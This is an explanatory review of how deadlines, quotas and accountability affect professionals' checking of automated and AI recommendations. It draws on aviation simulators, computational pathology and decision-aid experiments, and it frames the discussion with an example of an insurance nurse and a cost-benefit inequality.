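# Efficiency pressure and ethical motivation when professionals rely on automated tools

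## Why a professional may accept an automated answer without checking it

In many jobs, software now produces a first answer that a professional used to work out from scratch. A radiologist opens a scan that a program has already analyzed, a lawyer edits a brief that software drafted, and an insurance reviewer or a welfare caseworker sees a proposed decision before opening the file. Employers and regulators usually still expect the professional to check the answer before it affects anyone, but they also want the work done quickly and cheaply. *Efficiency pressure* means any demand to do more work in less time or at lower cost, whether from a deadline, a caseload, a target or a budget. Researchers who study how this pressure affects checking disagree about how much of the problem comes from people's attention and how much from their motives.

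Suppose a nurse reviews requests for home care at a health insurer. She has 30 files to finish today, each with a software recommendation to approve or deny. In file 17, the software recommends denial because the patient, who is recovering from a hip operation, can climb stairs. Four screens into the record, a physiotherapist has noted that he fell on the stairs last week. The recommendation would look wrong to anyone who read the whole file, but the nurse signs the denial.

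The nurse may never have opened the note. Or she may have read it, seen that the denial was a mistake and signed anyway, because changing it meant writing a justification, taking a call from her supervisor and missing her quota. The patient loses his care either way, but the two cases need very different remedies. A screen that showed the note next to the recommendation would help only if she had missed the note.

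### Not noticing and not acting

An *override* is a decision to depart from the tool's recommendation. The *override cost* is the missed target, written justification and supervisor's questions that follow from it. The *checking cost* is the time and effort needed to find out whether an output is right. A nurse who accepts either burden for the patient's sake, without reward or threat, shows *moral motivation*, a willingness to accept a burden because an act is right or protects others. If she signs all 30 files the way she signed file 17, the insurer has only a *nominal review*, meaning formal human approval with little or no examination of the case.

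Most of the terms for failures of attention come from research on cockpits and control rooms. *Automation complacency* is monitoring an automated system less closely than the task requires, usually because the system has seemed reliable. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when people handle several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. *Automation bias* is relying on an automated output, or the lack of one, instead of looking for and weighing other evidence. It leads to *omission errors*, where a person misses a problem because the tool did not flag it, and *commission errors*, where a person acts on a wrong output, as in the denial in file 17.

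*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026), a philosophical paper, divides the bias further into weak and strong forms. In *weak automation bias*, the user follows the tool without consulting available evidence against it. The researchers regard this as close to complacency and, where the stakes are high, as a kind of negligence. In *strong automation bias*, the user is aware of the evidence against the tool but follows it anyway because they trust the tool more.

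Strong automation bias, as Jovchevski and colleagues define it, requires trust in the tool. A nurse has it if she signs the denial because she believes the software over the physiotherapist, but not if she believes the physiotherapist and signs to protect her quota. They cite a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted that risk-assessment tools predicted behaviour well, yet preferred to use them because the tools lowered their own professional risk. They also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload, since a person who had no real chance to look at the evidence has not neglected it.

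*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports one of the few experiments that examined individual errors. Eighty-eight engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An automated aid diagnosed each fault, and the students could verify the diagnosis by clicking open the relevant readings. At the end of the session the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 11 students followed it. The experimenters then stopped the simulation and asked them what they had seen. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. Four had opened them all but could not report them correctly; three of these remembered a normal nitrogen flow when the display had shown a much lower one. The remaining student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could not clearly explain why they had followed it.

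So a person can look without noticing, and a log showing that the nurse opened the note would not prove that she took it in. But eleven people is a small sample for estimating proportions. Although the students rarely let through an error they knew about, the simulation gave them no reason to, since it had no quota and no supervisor who disliked disagreement. I would not assume the same rate in an insurer's office.

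Hurry can produce both failures in the same setting. Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, sent 40 seminary students one at a time to record a short talk in the next building. On the way, each student passed a man the experimenters had placed in a doorway, slumped, coughing and groaning. Of the students with time to spare, 63% offered some help, compared with 45% of those in a moderate hurry and 10% of those who had just been told they were late. Whether students were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan made no significant difference.

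Afterwards, almost all the hurried students said the man might have needed help, but some had thought of this only on reflection. They had not seen the situation in the alley as one that called for a moral decision. Others arrived agitated and seemed to have decided against stopping. The groups were small and no machine was involved, so the percentages can't be applied to software review, but they do make it hard to infer a professional's character from a failure to act under time pressure.

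### When checking is worth the trouble

A simple inequality shows how an employer's choices bear on the nurse. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data. She checks a file when

p(mH + F − o) > c

Here p is the probability that the output is wrong, H is the harm to others if it is, and m is the weight she gives that harm. F is the penalty she expects for passing an error, o is the burden of overriding the output, and c is the burden of checking it. If she signs without checking, she bears mH + F with probability p. If she checks, she always bears c, and with probability p she finds an error and also bears o. Checking has the lower expected burden when c + po < p(mH + F), which rearranges to the line above. The derivation assumes that a check always finds the error and that an override always prevents the harm.

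Everything here can be counted in minutes of her own time. Suppose mH is 200, meaning she would give up 200 unrewarded minutes to spare one patient a wrongful denial. Suppose also that F is 200, o is zero and p is 0.05. Checking a file is then worth 0.05 × 400 = 20 minutes to her. It takes 15 minutes, so she checks, and checking 30 files takes her seven and a half hours.

If c doubles to 30, because the insurer has moved the clinical notes to a separate system or because a backlog has made her time scarcer, checking is still worth only 20, so she stops. If c stays at 15 but a new target penalises her 150 for each override, checking is worth 0.05 × 250 = 12.5, so she again stops, although in both cases she cares about the patients as much as she did before.

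The target stops her from looking for errors, but she would still correct any she found. Once she has found an error, c is already spent and p is 1, so she overrides whenever mH + F exceeds o. Here mH + F is 400 and the override cost, o, is 150. She would knowingly sign an error only if o exceeded 400, or 200 if the insurer never penalised a wrongful denial. Some apparent inattention may therefore be motivated, and evidence that reviewers rarely pass errors knowingly does not show that incentives are harmless.

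If a professional notices something odd enough in a file to raise p to 0.5, checking is worth 125 minutes even under the target. On these numbers, the pressure causes harm when files look ordinary.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) offers evidence that people do respond to such incentives. Across five experiments, 731 participants worked on mazes with help from a simulated AI. Adding an explanation to the AI's answer made people less likely to accept a wrong one in harder mazes, because following the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze, but not in easy mazes. Explanations that were easier to check reduced acceptance of wrong answers further, and so did higher pay for accuracy in an experiment with 114 people. The results support the roles of c and, more loosely, F, because a forgone bonus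 resembles a penalty. They do not test mH or o, because a wrong turn in a maze hurts no third party and no supervisor objected when a participant disagreed with the AI.

The nurse must also guess p, the chance that the tool is wrong. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an independent researcher's mathematical treatment of time saved with AI, gives an example in which a worker needs five minutes on average to find an error and ten to repair it, while a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. Checking then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of the tool's outputs are wrong. To be 95% confident that a tool's error rate is lower than that, someone would have to check 352 of its outputs and find no errors, which is nearly 12 days of the nurse's files.

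A worker who believes the tool errs ten times less often than it does can save about 12 minutes of working time per task but lose 33.5 minutes overall once the extra errors are counted. Lijo notes that the consequences of those errors often fall on someone else. If the worker counts only a tenth of the 600 minutes lost to an error, the same formula makes checking worthwhile only once the tool is wrong 10% of the time.

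A small change in circumstances can decide whether a professional checks at all. If the nurse considers checking an ordinary file worth 20 minutes, the nurse checks every such file when a check takes 19 minutes and none when it takes 21. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) finds similar jumps in a fuller model, where a worker chooses how readily to hand a task to AI and how hard to verify the result. A slight difference in skill at spotting errors can abruptly change how a worker works, and some workers switch to handing the task over with no verification. This requires no bias or misplaced trust, only that the worker and the institution value outcomes differently. In the model's worked example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the institution. A shortcut can therefore benefit the worker and hurt the employer.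 Neither figure includes the interests of the patient, who has the most to lose.

### What the model leaves out

The inequality describes choices, so it does not cover lapses of attention. The four students who opened every reading and absorbed none of them had made the effort to check but gained nothing from it. Raising F would not obviously have helped them, and the flight-simulator experiments on complacency and accountability test how far such pressure works.

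The model also treats m as fixed, although incentives may change it. *An Economic Model of Moral Motivation* (Brekke, Kverndokk and Nyborg, 2003) assumes that people like to think of themselves as socially responsible and compare their conduct with a moral ideal. A payment or charge changes the financial incentive to act well, but it can also change the ideal, and contributions may then fall. *Crowding out* is the weakening of a moral or other inner motive by a payment, fine or control, as may have happened when day-care centres in Haifa fined parents for arriving late. If it happened to the nurse, a penalty for passing errors would raise F but lower m, so its effect on how much she checks would be uncertain.

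Efficiency also has moral value. While the nurse reads file 17, the thirteen people after it are waiting for an answer, and some of them need care tonight. Money spent on review cannot pay for treatment. Darley and Batson saw the same difficulty in their seminarians, who were hurrying because an experimenter was depending on them, and concluded that "conflict, rather than callousness" could explain the failure to stop. Part of the checking cost c may therefore fall on other patients, and a nurse who cares about all 30 could have a moral reason to check some files less.

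## Flight-simulator experiments on complacency and accountability

Much of the evidence on complacency comes from a desktop simulation of a few piloting tasks. To simulate steering, participants use a joystick to keep a drifting target lined up with a marker. They also manage the fuel supply and watch gauges for needles that stray out of range. Experimenters can assign the gauges to an automatic routine that deals with most faults, leaving participants to catch the ones it misses.

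Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people do a flight-simulator task for four 30-minute sessions while an automated routine checked for faults. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of faults, either 87.5% or about 56%. For the others, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. Participants with a constant rate noticed about 33% of the faults the routine missed, compared with 82% for those with a changing rate. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes.

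The experimenters also had people monitor the gauges without having to steer or manage fuel. People then caught nearly all the faults that the automated routine missed, whether or not its reliability was constant. This suggests that steady automation does not by itself make people careless.

Competition for attention is the more likely explanation. Steering needs constant correction and a lapse is obvious at once, whereas neglecting a gauge usually has no consequences because the automated routine handles the problem. After 20 uneventful minutes, the gauges are the obvious thing to check less often. Employers create the same competition when they ask staff to review automated decisions between phone calls and a backlog of their own cases. But the sessions lasted half an hour, so they don't show that someone who only reviewed decisions all day would stay attentive.

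### The same flights with and without an aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, compared people with and without an automated aid. In *Automation*, the project's final report to NASA, Skitka explains that eighty students flew eight short simulated flights with a total of 100 events, such as a needle entering a red zone or the aircraft passing a marker on the map. The students had to press a button in response to each event. For half of them, an aid announced the events and said which button to press, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

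The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid did not announce, compared with 0.18 for the unaided students. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and only one of them followed none.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) treated the gap as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. Yet the aided students did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided students. They gained about 11 on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and lost about 6 on the 12 that it got wrong. If mistakes on those 12 had mattered twice as much as other mistakes, the aid would have done more harm than good. An employer who counts correct answers would buy the aid, which could be a bad decision if it tends to fail where mistakes do the most harm.

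On average, the students guessed that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, when the actual figure was 94%. In the terms of the nurse's inequality, they overestimated p and still didn't check. Their errors were more closely associated with a feeling that the aid had taken over the job. Students who agreed more strongly that it let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map tended to follow more wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.66. But students filled in the questionnaire after flying, so some may have been describing what they had just done rather than an attitude that caused it.

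Skitka also reports a follow-up with 144 students that tested several obvious remedies. Some students flew with a co-pilot who shared the monitoring. This made no difference to either kind of error, perhaps because the co-pilots also had 75 multiplication problems to work through. Displaying "Verify" beside each instruction had no measurable effect, and neither did telling students during training that they must verify every instruction.

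One form of training reduced one kind of error. The experimenters told a third group that people tend to over-rely on automated aids, described the two kinds of error and explained how to avoid them. These students followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed as many unannounced events as everyone else. A forewarned person can check the gauge when an instruction arrives, but has no such prompt when the aid fails to report an event. The result for pairs should also worry any insurer that relies on a second signature, if the second reviewer has a full caseload of her own.

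### Accountable for what?

A penalty for letting errors through ought to make checking more worthwhile. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, tested a mild version of this on the same kind of simulated flight. They led some students to expect that they would have to justify their overall performance afterwards, others the accuracy of their decisions, others how fast they responded and others how well they steered. A comparison group was not accountable for anything.

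Students who were accountable for overall performance or for accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for response time or for steering did not reduce these errors. Expecting to explain themselves therefore helped students only when the explanation would have to cover their errors.

Suppose the insurer holds the nurse accountable for speed, and her supervisor reviews with her every Friday how many files she has closed. It can truthfully tell a regulator that its reviewers are accountable, but on this evidence the meetings will do little to stop her from passing wrong denials. In the inequality, F rises only if somebody asks about errors. Questions about speed are more likely to raise c, because she now has to justify every minute she spends checking. The experiment does not establish that rise in c, because it found only that accountability for speed failed to help,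 not that it makes people check less than they would if nobody asked them anything.

Accountability for overall performance did work, so an employer may not have to stop measuring speed, provided that errors count in the same assessment. But errors are harder to see than speed. A supervisor can see how many files the nurse closed by the end of the day, while a wrongful denial may come to light only if the patient appeals. An employer who means to judge staff on both could easily end up judging them on speed. Accountability may also have less effect in an office than in the simulator, because checking the aid in the simulator took only a glance at another part of the screen, while the nurse has to read four screens of clinical notes.

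Professional pilots responded differently from the students. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly computerised "glass-cockpit" aircraft fly scenarios in which the automation sometimes failed. Imposing accountability on the pilots had no significant effect. But those who said they felt accountable for their performance, and for how they worked with the automation, double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) had already described this association in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*.

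Perhaps the experimenters' demand for accountability added little for people whose licence already depends on their conduct. The feeling of accountability that did go with careful checking sounds closer to moral motivation than to fear of an interview, but the result is weak evidence that professional conscience can replace supervision. The researchers found the pattern afterwards, when they grouped pilots by how they described themselves, and careful pilots may simply be the ones who describe themselves as accountable. The pilots' memories were not fully reliable either, as some recalled warning signs that would be expected with a fault but had never appeared.

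Later experiments on accountability produced conflicting results. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students whom the experimenters held accountable. Kupfer and colleagues (2023) had 93 people choose job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. Stressing their responsibility did not make them check more thoroughly, but telling them that the AI could be wrong did.

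In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 experiments, Romeo and Conti (2025) cite the dashboard result and an earlier review to argue that accountability lacks empirical support as a remedy. This conclusion seems too strong, because they searched only for studies published since 2015 and so left out the experiment in which Skitka and colleagues varied what people were accountable for. A general reminder of responsibility may also be much weaker than the prospect of having to justify particular decisions.

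### Experts, practice and the case for looking less often

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review gives little reason to expect experienced staff to do better than undergraduates. They concluded that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. They also concluded that automation bias affects both groups, occurs in teams as well as individuals, and persists despite training and instructions.

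Parasuraman and Manzey also argued that the two problems share a cause. They thought attention also played a part in automation bias, which researchers had tended to treat as a reasoning shortcut in which people let the machine's answer replace their own judgement. Their conclusion about training needs a small correction, because in Skitka's follow-up, explaining the bias cut commission errors by about a third. But the students who had that training still followed more than four in ten wrong instructions.

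Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the idea of complacency in 2000. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they wrote that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the real fault may lie in the system's design. Someone monitoring several things cannot watch them all constantly. If one of them almost never goes wrong, checking it rarely may be sensible, but even someone who follows that policy perfectly will sometimes miss a fault. To show complacency, a researcher would have to show that the person checked less often than was optimal, which a missed fault alone does not establish.

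In Skitka's flights, a needle that entered the red zone stayed there for ten seconds and then returned to normal. To be certain of catching every event, a student had to check the gauges at least every ten seconds, or 400 times over the eight flights. A student who did this would catch more than 70 events without an aid, but with the aid would catch only four that it had not already announced. A student with the aid who checked every 30 seconds instead would catch about a third of the unannounced events and have more attention left for steering, and it is hard to call that negligent.

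The defence is weaker for commission errors. Six of the aid's 94 announcements were wrong, so a student who checked the gauge or map after each one would find an error about once in every 16 checks, compared with one in 100 for constant watching. The student also knew exactly when to check. In file 17, too, the software gives the nurse a specific claim that can be checked against the record.

SKYbrary, an aviation-safety reference site, notes that the best way to divide attention is hard to work out. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigns penalties to different ways of dividing attention in a multi-task flight simulation, then compares the one with the lowest penalty with how people behaved in earlier experiments. The evidence for complacency was mixed. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than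 others, but they improved over time, when growing complacency should have made them worse. The model also implies that the best way to divide attention is the same however reliable the automation is, so high reliability alone would not justify monitoring less. A model with different penalties might well give a different answer.

Some tasks have a clearer standard for how much checking is enough. In Manzey and colleagues' life-support simulation, each diagnosis had a definite set of readings to check, so anyone who skipped some had checked too little. Much professional review is more like this than like watching gauges. For example, a claims reviewer usually knows which documents are relevant to a claim, even if she has no time to read them.

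Any optimum also depends on whose interests are counted. The nurse may be behaving optimally for herself when she signs without reading, but that may change once the patient's loss is fully counted. Moray and Inagaki give a good reason not to blame her for a single missed note, but an insurer can't use their argument to decide how many missed notes its patients should have to accept.

Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose work Aerossurance also discusses, would drop the word "complacency" and ask whether a person failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and accepted it. This separates the two versions of the nurse from the start, but an investigator still has to find out whether the nurse who signed the form missed the risk or accepted it.

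### Newer AI tools, explanations and deciding first

Romeo and Conti found the same broad pattern in experiments with newer AI tools, including some with experienced professionals. In one study they cover, 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. In another study, radiologists rated advice labelled as coming from an AI as lower in quality but still relied on it.

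Some experiments found no automation bias. One tested 124 police officers, who tended to accept a recommendation when it fitted their own judgement and resist it when it didn't. Two others, on decisions about teachers' jobs and on mental health diagnoses, had similar results. Romeo and Conti reply that these studies can't explain why some people, like the radiologists, distrust the advice and still follow it. A simpler reading is that people differ in how strong a view they hold before they see the recommendation. A police officer with a strong hunch can weigh the recommendation against it, while a tired reviewer on file 17 may not have formed a view.

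The old findings therefore seem to carry over in kind, but the percentages should not be reused. Most of the tools in these experiments gave one recommendation for each decision, such as a diagnosis, a score or a classification. A twenty-page brief drafted by a tool takes much more checking, and Romeo and Conti report that heavy workloads and complex tasks make people rely on AI more.

The evidence that showing people the AI's reasons helps is poor. Heatmaps that highlighted suspicious areas of a mammogram helped radiologists when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. In other experiments in the review, complicated explanations added to people's mental load, and those with very little detail were especially misleading when the AI was wrong. Offering several types of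 explanation did not help people spot wrong advice either.

The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues are the main exception. They suggest that an explanation can reduce errors if it makes the answer easier to check, but may increase them if it only makes the answer sound better supported. For the nurse, a link to the physiotherapist's note would be more useful than a paragraph defending the denial.

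Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer has better support. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) had 199 people choose ingredient substitutions with AI advice. Some had to give their own answer first, while others had to wait for the advice or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them less because they took more mental effort. Agudo and colleagues (2024) similarly found that people judging a defendant's guilt were more likely to agree with the AI's wrong assessments if they saw them before making their own judgment.

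Cabitza and colleagues (2023) compared deciding before and after seeing an AI's reading in a study of 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists. Seeing the AI's reading first improved diagnostic accuracy, but it also made wrong advice more influential. Doctors who decided first sometimes clung to their own reading when the AI's differed, and when the two matched, they could come to trust the AI too much afterwards. If a tool is right far more often than its user, making the user decide first could well produce more errors in total, even though it protects patients the tool would have misdiagnosed.

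Deciding before seeing the tool's recommendation also uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. A nurse who must first decide all 30 files herself still does nearly all of her old job, and under a quota she may start entering a token first answer to get to the recommendation. Under pressure, people can also abandon a sincere first answer. Cao and colleagues (2023) let people form a view before showing them the AI's suggestion, and found that those with less time to settle on a final answer were drawn more strongly towards the AI's.

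## Pathologists working with AI against the clock

Before a laboratory sequences a tumour's DNA, a pathologist usually looks at a slice of the tissue and estimates what share of its cells are cancerous. Direct sequencing needs at least 25%. If the true figure is 15% and the pathologist says 30%, the test may miss a mutation and lead doctors to the wrong treatment. Counting the cells would be more accurate but takes too long for routine work, so pathologists judge by eye, and their estimates vary widely.

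*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) used this task to test how professionals treat an AI's answer when they are short of time. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same data more fully. The 28 participants included 25 pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years' experience. They first estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images without AI. After a two-week break, they assessed the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half the images in each round, a clock counted down from ten seconds.

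The AI was a working cell-detection program, so its mistakes were real. It was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Unlike the people in the flight simulators, the pathologists had only one task at a time, so any effect of time pressure did not come from multitasking.

### Smaller errors on average, and some new ones

With the AI, the pathologists' average error fell from about 14.4 percentage points to 12.0. Under time pressure, it rose from 13.6 to 15.3 when they worked alone and from 11.7 to 12.2 with the AI, although the overall effect of time pressure was not statistically significant. On these figures, hurried pathologists with the AI did slightly better than unhurried ones without it, which an employer could take as a reason to speed up the work. But everyone worked alone first and with the AI second, so some of the improvement may have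 come from having already seen the images.

The average error also doesn't show whether an estimate falls on the correct side of 25%, which matters most for the patient. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, pathologists moved their estimate to the AI's side of that threshold. Twenty-nine of these switches corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. The AI could therefore reduce the average error while introducing slightly more threshold mistakes than it corrected, though a split of 38 to 29 could easily be chance.

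Rosbach and colleagues report these 38 cases as a 7% rate of automation bias. The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the pathologist had been wrong from the start, so the risk must be higher when a pathologist with a correct first estimate gets wrong advice. But the AI may not have caused all 38 errors. Nobody repeated the estimates without the AI, and a pathologist who says 23% one week might well say 27% two weeks later without any advice.

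These errors were equally common with and without time pressure, occurring in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. Time pressure seemed to make them worse, with the final estimates in these cases off by an average of 27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without it. But with so few cases, the experiment could easily have missed a rise in frequency from 7% to 10%. The errors also varied so much in size that a gap of eight points would appear nearly one time in five even if time pressure had no effect, according to a rough calculation that treats the cases as independent.

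### How far the advice moved the answer

The researchers also measured how strongly the AI's advice pulled on every estimate, whether or not it crossed the threshold. They calculated reliance as

|final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − advice|)

where "first" is the estimate the pathologist made alone and "final" is the one made with the AI. If the final answer lies between the first estimate and the advice, the bottom line is simply the gap between those two, and the measure gives the share of the gap that the pathologist crossed. Ignoring the advice scores 0 and adopting it entirely scores 1. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the clock to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017).

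Suppose a pathologist's first estimate is 40% and the AI's is 60%. With reliance of 0.48, the final answer is 40 + 0.48 × 20 = 49.6%. With reliance of 0.54, it is 50.8%. Time pressure therefore changes the answer by 1.2 points, in a task where the average error is about 12 points.

A shift that small matters only near a threshold. If the pathologist's first estimate is 20% and the AI's is 30%, the final answer is 24.8% without time pressure and 25.4% with it, so with a threshold between those two answers, the sample goes forward for sequencing only when the pathologist is in a hurry. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between the first estimate and the AI's, the extra reliance under time pressure changes the outcome in about 6% of the cases where the two estimates fall on opposite sides of it. Some of those changes are for the better.

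This assumes that everyone moves part of the way. An average of 0.54 could also come from people who accept the AI's figure outright on about half the images and ignore it on the others. Time pressure would then cause a few large shifts, which would matter much more to the patients concerned.

The measure could also exaggerate the effect of hurry because it ignores direction. A pathologist who moves away from the AI's 60%, from 40% to 36%, still scores 0.14. Someone who never looked at the AI but gave slightly different answers on different days would appear to rely on it. Hurried estimates are probably less consistent, which could raise the score without any extra deference. A separate regression that accounts for direction gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.41 without the clock and 0.48 with it. That supports the finding, but the researchers did not test whether the two weights differed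 significantly.

Greater reliance is harmful only if the advice is bad, and the pathologists seemed to tell good advice from bad. In the same kind of analysis, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the pathologist's first answer, and 0.30 when it was further away. Part of this difference may come from the pathologists looking more carefully the second time, since that would also bring them closer to the AI whenever the AI was right. The researchers did not report whether time pressure made people worse at telling good advice from bad, which would be the most useful thing to know about hurried review.

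### Experience and confidence

More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. Reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale, from under five years' experience to over 15. The most experienced group would therefore score about 0.18 lower than the least experienced, three times the effect of time pressure, though only two participants had under five years' experience. This is compatible with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that experts are also prone to automation bias, since experts can rely on the AI less and still be biased. Experienced pathologists may also be ignoring good advice.

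Pathologists who were more confident when working alone relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were more confident when working with it relied on it more. This second pattern may arise because relying on the AI raises confidence, since a pathologist who ends up close to the AI's figure has a reason to feel sure of it. It therefore doesn't show that the AI makes people overconfident and that overconfidence makes them defer.

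Time pressure barely affected the pathologists' confidence when they worked with the AI. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.65 without time pressure and 3.63 with it, according to a companion paper, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024). If that holds in ordinary work, a manager can't count on staff to notice when the pace has begun to affect their judgement.

### Other experiments on hurry and reliance

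Relying on a tool when time is short can be right. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) describes an experiment by Rice and Keller (2009) in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they complied with the aid and did as well as it or better. In the follow-up experiment, this benefit was smaller when the targets were easy to find.

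Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, found no such shift. They had 45 novices search X-ray images of bags for guns and knives, with either five or ten seconds per image. The shorter limit reduced accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%, but people did not depend more on the aid. Rieger and colleagues point out that Rice's experiments used much tighter limits, which may have left people little choice but to rely on the aid. The aid in the luggage study was also right only 85% of the time, compared with 88.3% for people working without it, so there was little to gain from following it more closely.

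Rieger and Manzey found in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* that time pressure no longer harmed performance in a simulated medical search when people had a highly reliable aid. People searched less of the image when they were hurried, and also when they had the aid. But the person and the aid together always did worse than the aid alone. An employer could safely remove the person only if the aid's remaining errors were no more harmful than the ones people add.

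Whether people see the advice before or after making their own judgment also seems to matter. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), 316 people prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by working through sets of logical rules. When the AI's recommendation came first, people accepted its wrong or second-best answers 41% of the time without timers on the screen and 59% with them. When people had to answer before seeing the recommendation, the rate rose only from 36% to 44%. In luggage screening, too, an aid has protected performance from time pressure only when its advice came after the screener's own inspection.

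The stronger pull towards the AI in the experiment by Cao and colleagues is less certain because Swaroop and colleagues summarise the experiment differently. In their summary, having less time for the final decision usually reduced reliance on the AI, and the results depended on the task.

An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people, found no significant rise in overreliance when the timers came and went every five minutes. Once people had worked against the timers, they kept up much the same pace without them, perhaps out of habit, which may explain the result. A busy month in a claims office could affect how staff review files in the quieter month after, although nobody has shown that a habit learned in a few minutes of puzzles lasts that long.

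Time pressure can also make people worse at using advice without making them more deferential. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked 302 people to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. In one condition, people had to answer within 30 seconds to earn a bonus. They took about 20 seconds, compared with 30 without a limit, so they rushed more than they needed to. One participant described "relying on the AI's decision" in the timed cases. But among people who saw explanations with the advice, the time limit made them less likely both to adopt correct advice and to resist wrong advice, which looks more like trouble telling good advice from bad than simple deference.

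The same experiment tested a penalty of 80 cents for each wrong answer. People facing it spent 40% longer on their first decision and 10% longer considering the advice, yet their accuracy hardly changed. People are little better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so extra effort could do little to improve their accuracy. The nurse's inequality assumes that a check always finds the error. If the file doesn't contain what a reviewer needs to find it, a penalty could make her slower and more anxious without protecting anyone.

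Deadlines at work usually run to hours or days, like those that some lawyers have blamed for court filings that cited invented cases. For *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave 40 freelance developers either one hour or four to build a web application with AI tools of their choice. The researchers used another AI model to estimate how many steps each developer would have needed without help. AI saved an average of 45% of those steps in the one-hour group and 31% in the four-hour group (p = 0.018). Developers with one hour also reused the AI's output directly about twice as often. These results show more delegation, which is not necessarily a mistake when time is short. Simpler measures, such as the share of AI-written code, did not differ significantly between the groups.

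In these experiments, the evidence that hurried people examine less is stronger than the evidence that they agree with the tool more. Whether examining less leads them to agree more seems to depend on how tight the time limit is, how good the tool is compared with its user, and whether the user has already formed a view.

Most of the experiments also leave out the main attraction of a shortcut under a quota, which is that people can use the time they save. A pathologist with ten seconds for each image gains nothing by accepting the AI's figure after three seconds, whereas the nurse can spend the minutes she saves on file 17 on the next file, or go home on time. The alien puzzles come closest to her position, because people had 20 minutes to treat as many patients as they could. Those puzzles also produced one of the clearest increases in overreliance. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that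 pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of specimens rather than a countdown. Their small effect should not reassure a hospital that is planning to raise caseloads.

### Hurry and concern for other people

Wrong answers in these experiments harmed no patients, so the experiments can't show whether hurry weakens moral motivation. Darley and Batson's experiment with seminarians is more relevant because the students met a person who seemed to need help. Five of the eight unhurried students helped, but only one of the ten most hurried did. The direction of the result is believable, but its size is very uncertain, because one more helper in the hurried group would have doubled that group's rate.

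Related research on honesty tests whether people who must act quickly are more likely to serve themselves. In *Honesty Requires Time (and Lack of Justifications)*, Shalvi, Eldar and Bereby-Meyer (2012) had people roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. Those who had to answer quickly reported higher numbers, which suggested that people's first impulse is to cheat and that honesty takes thought. Van der Cruyssen and colleagues (2020) repeated one of the experiments twice with larger samples and found no such effect. Capraro (2017) found that time pressure made people more honest in a deception game.

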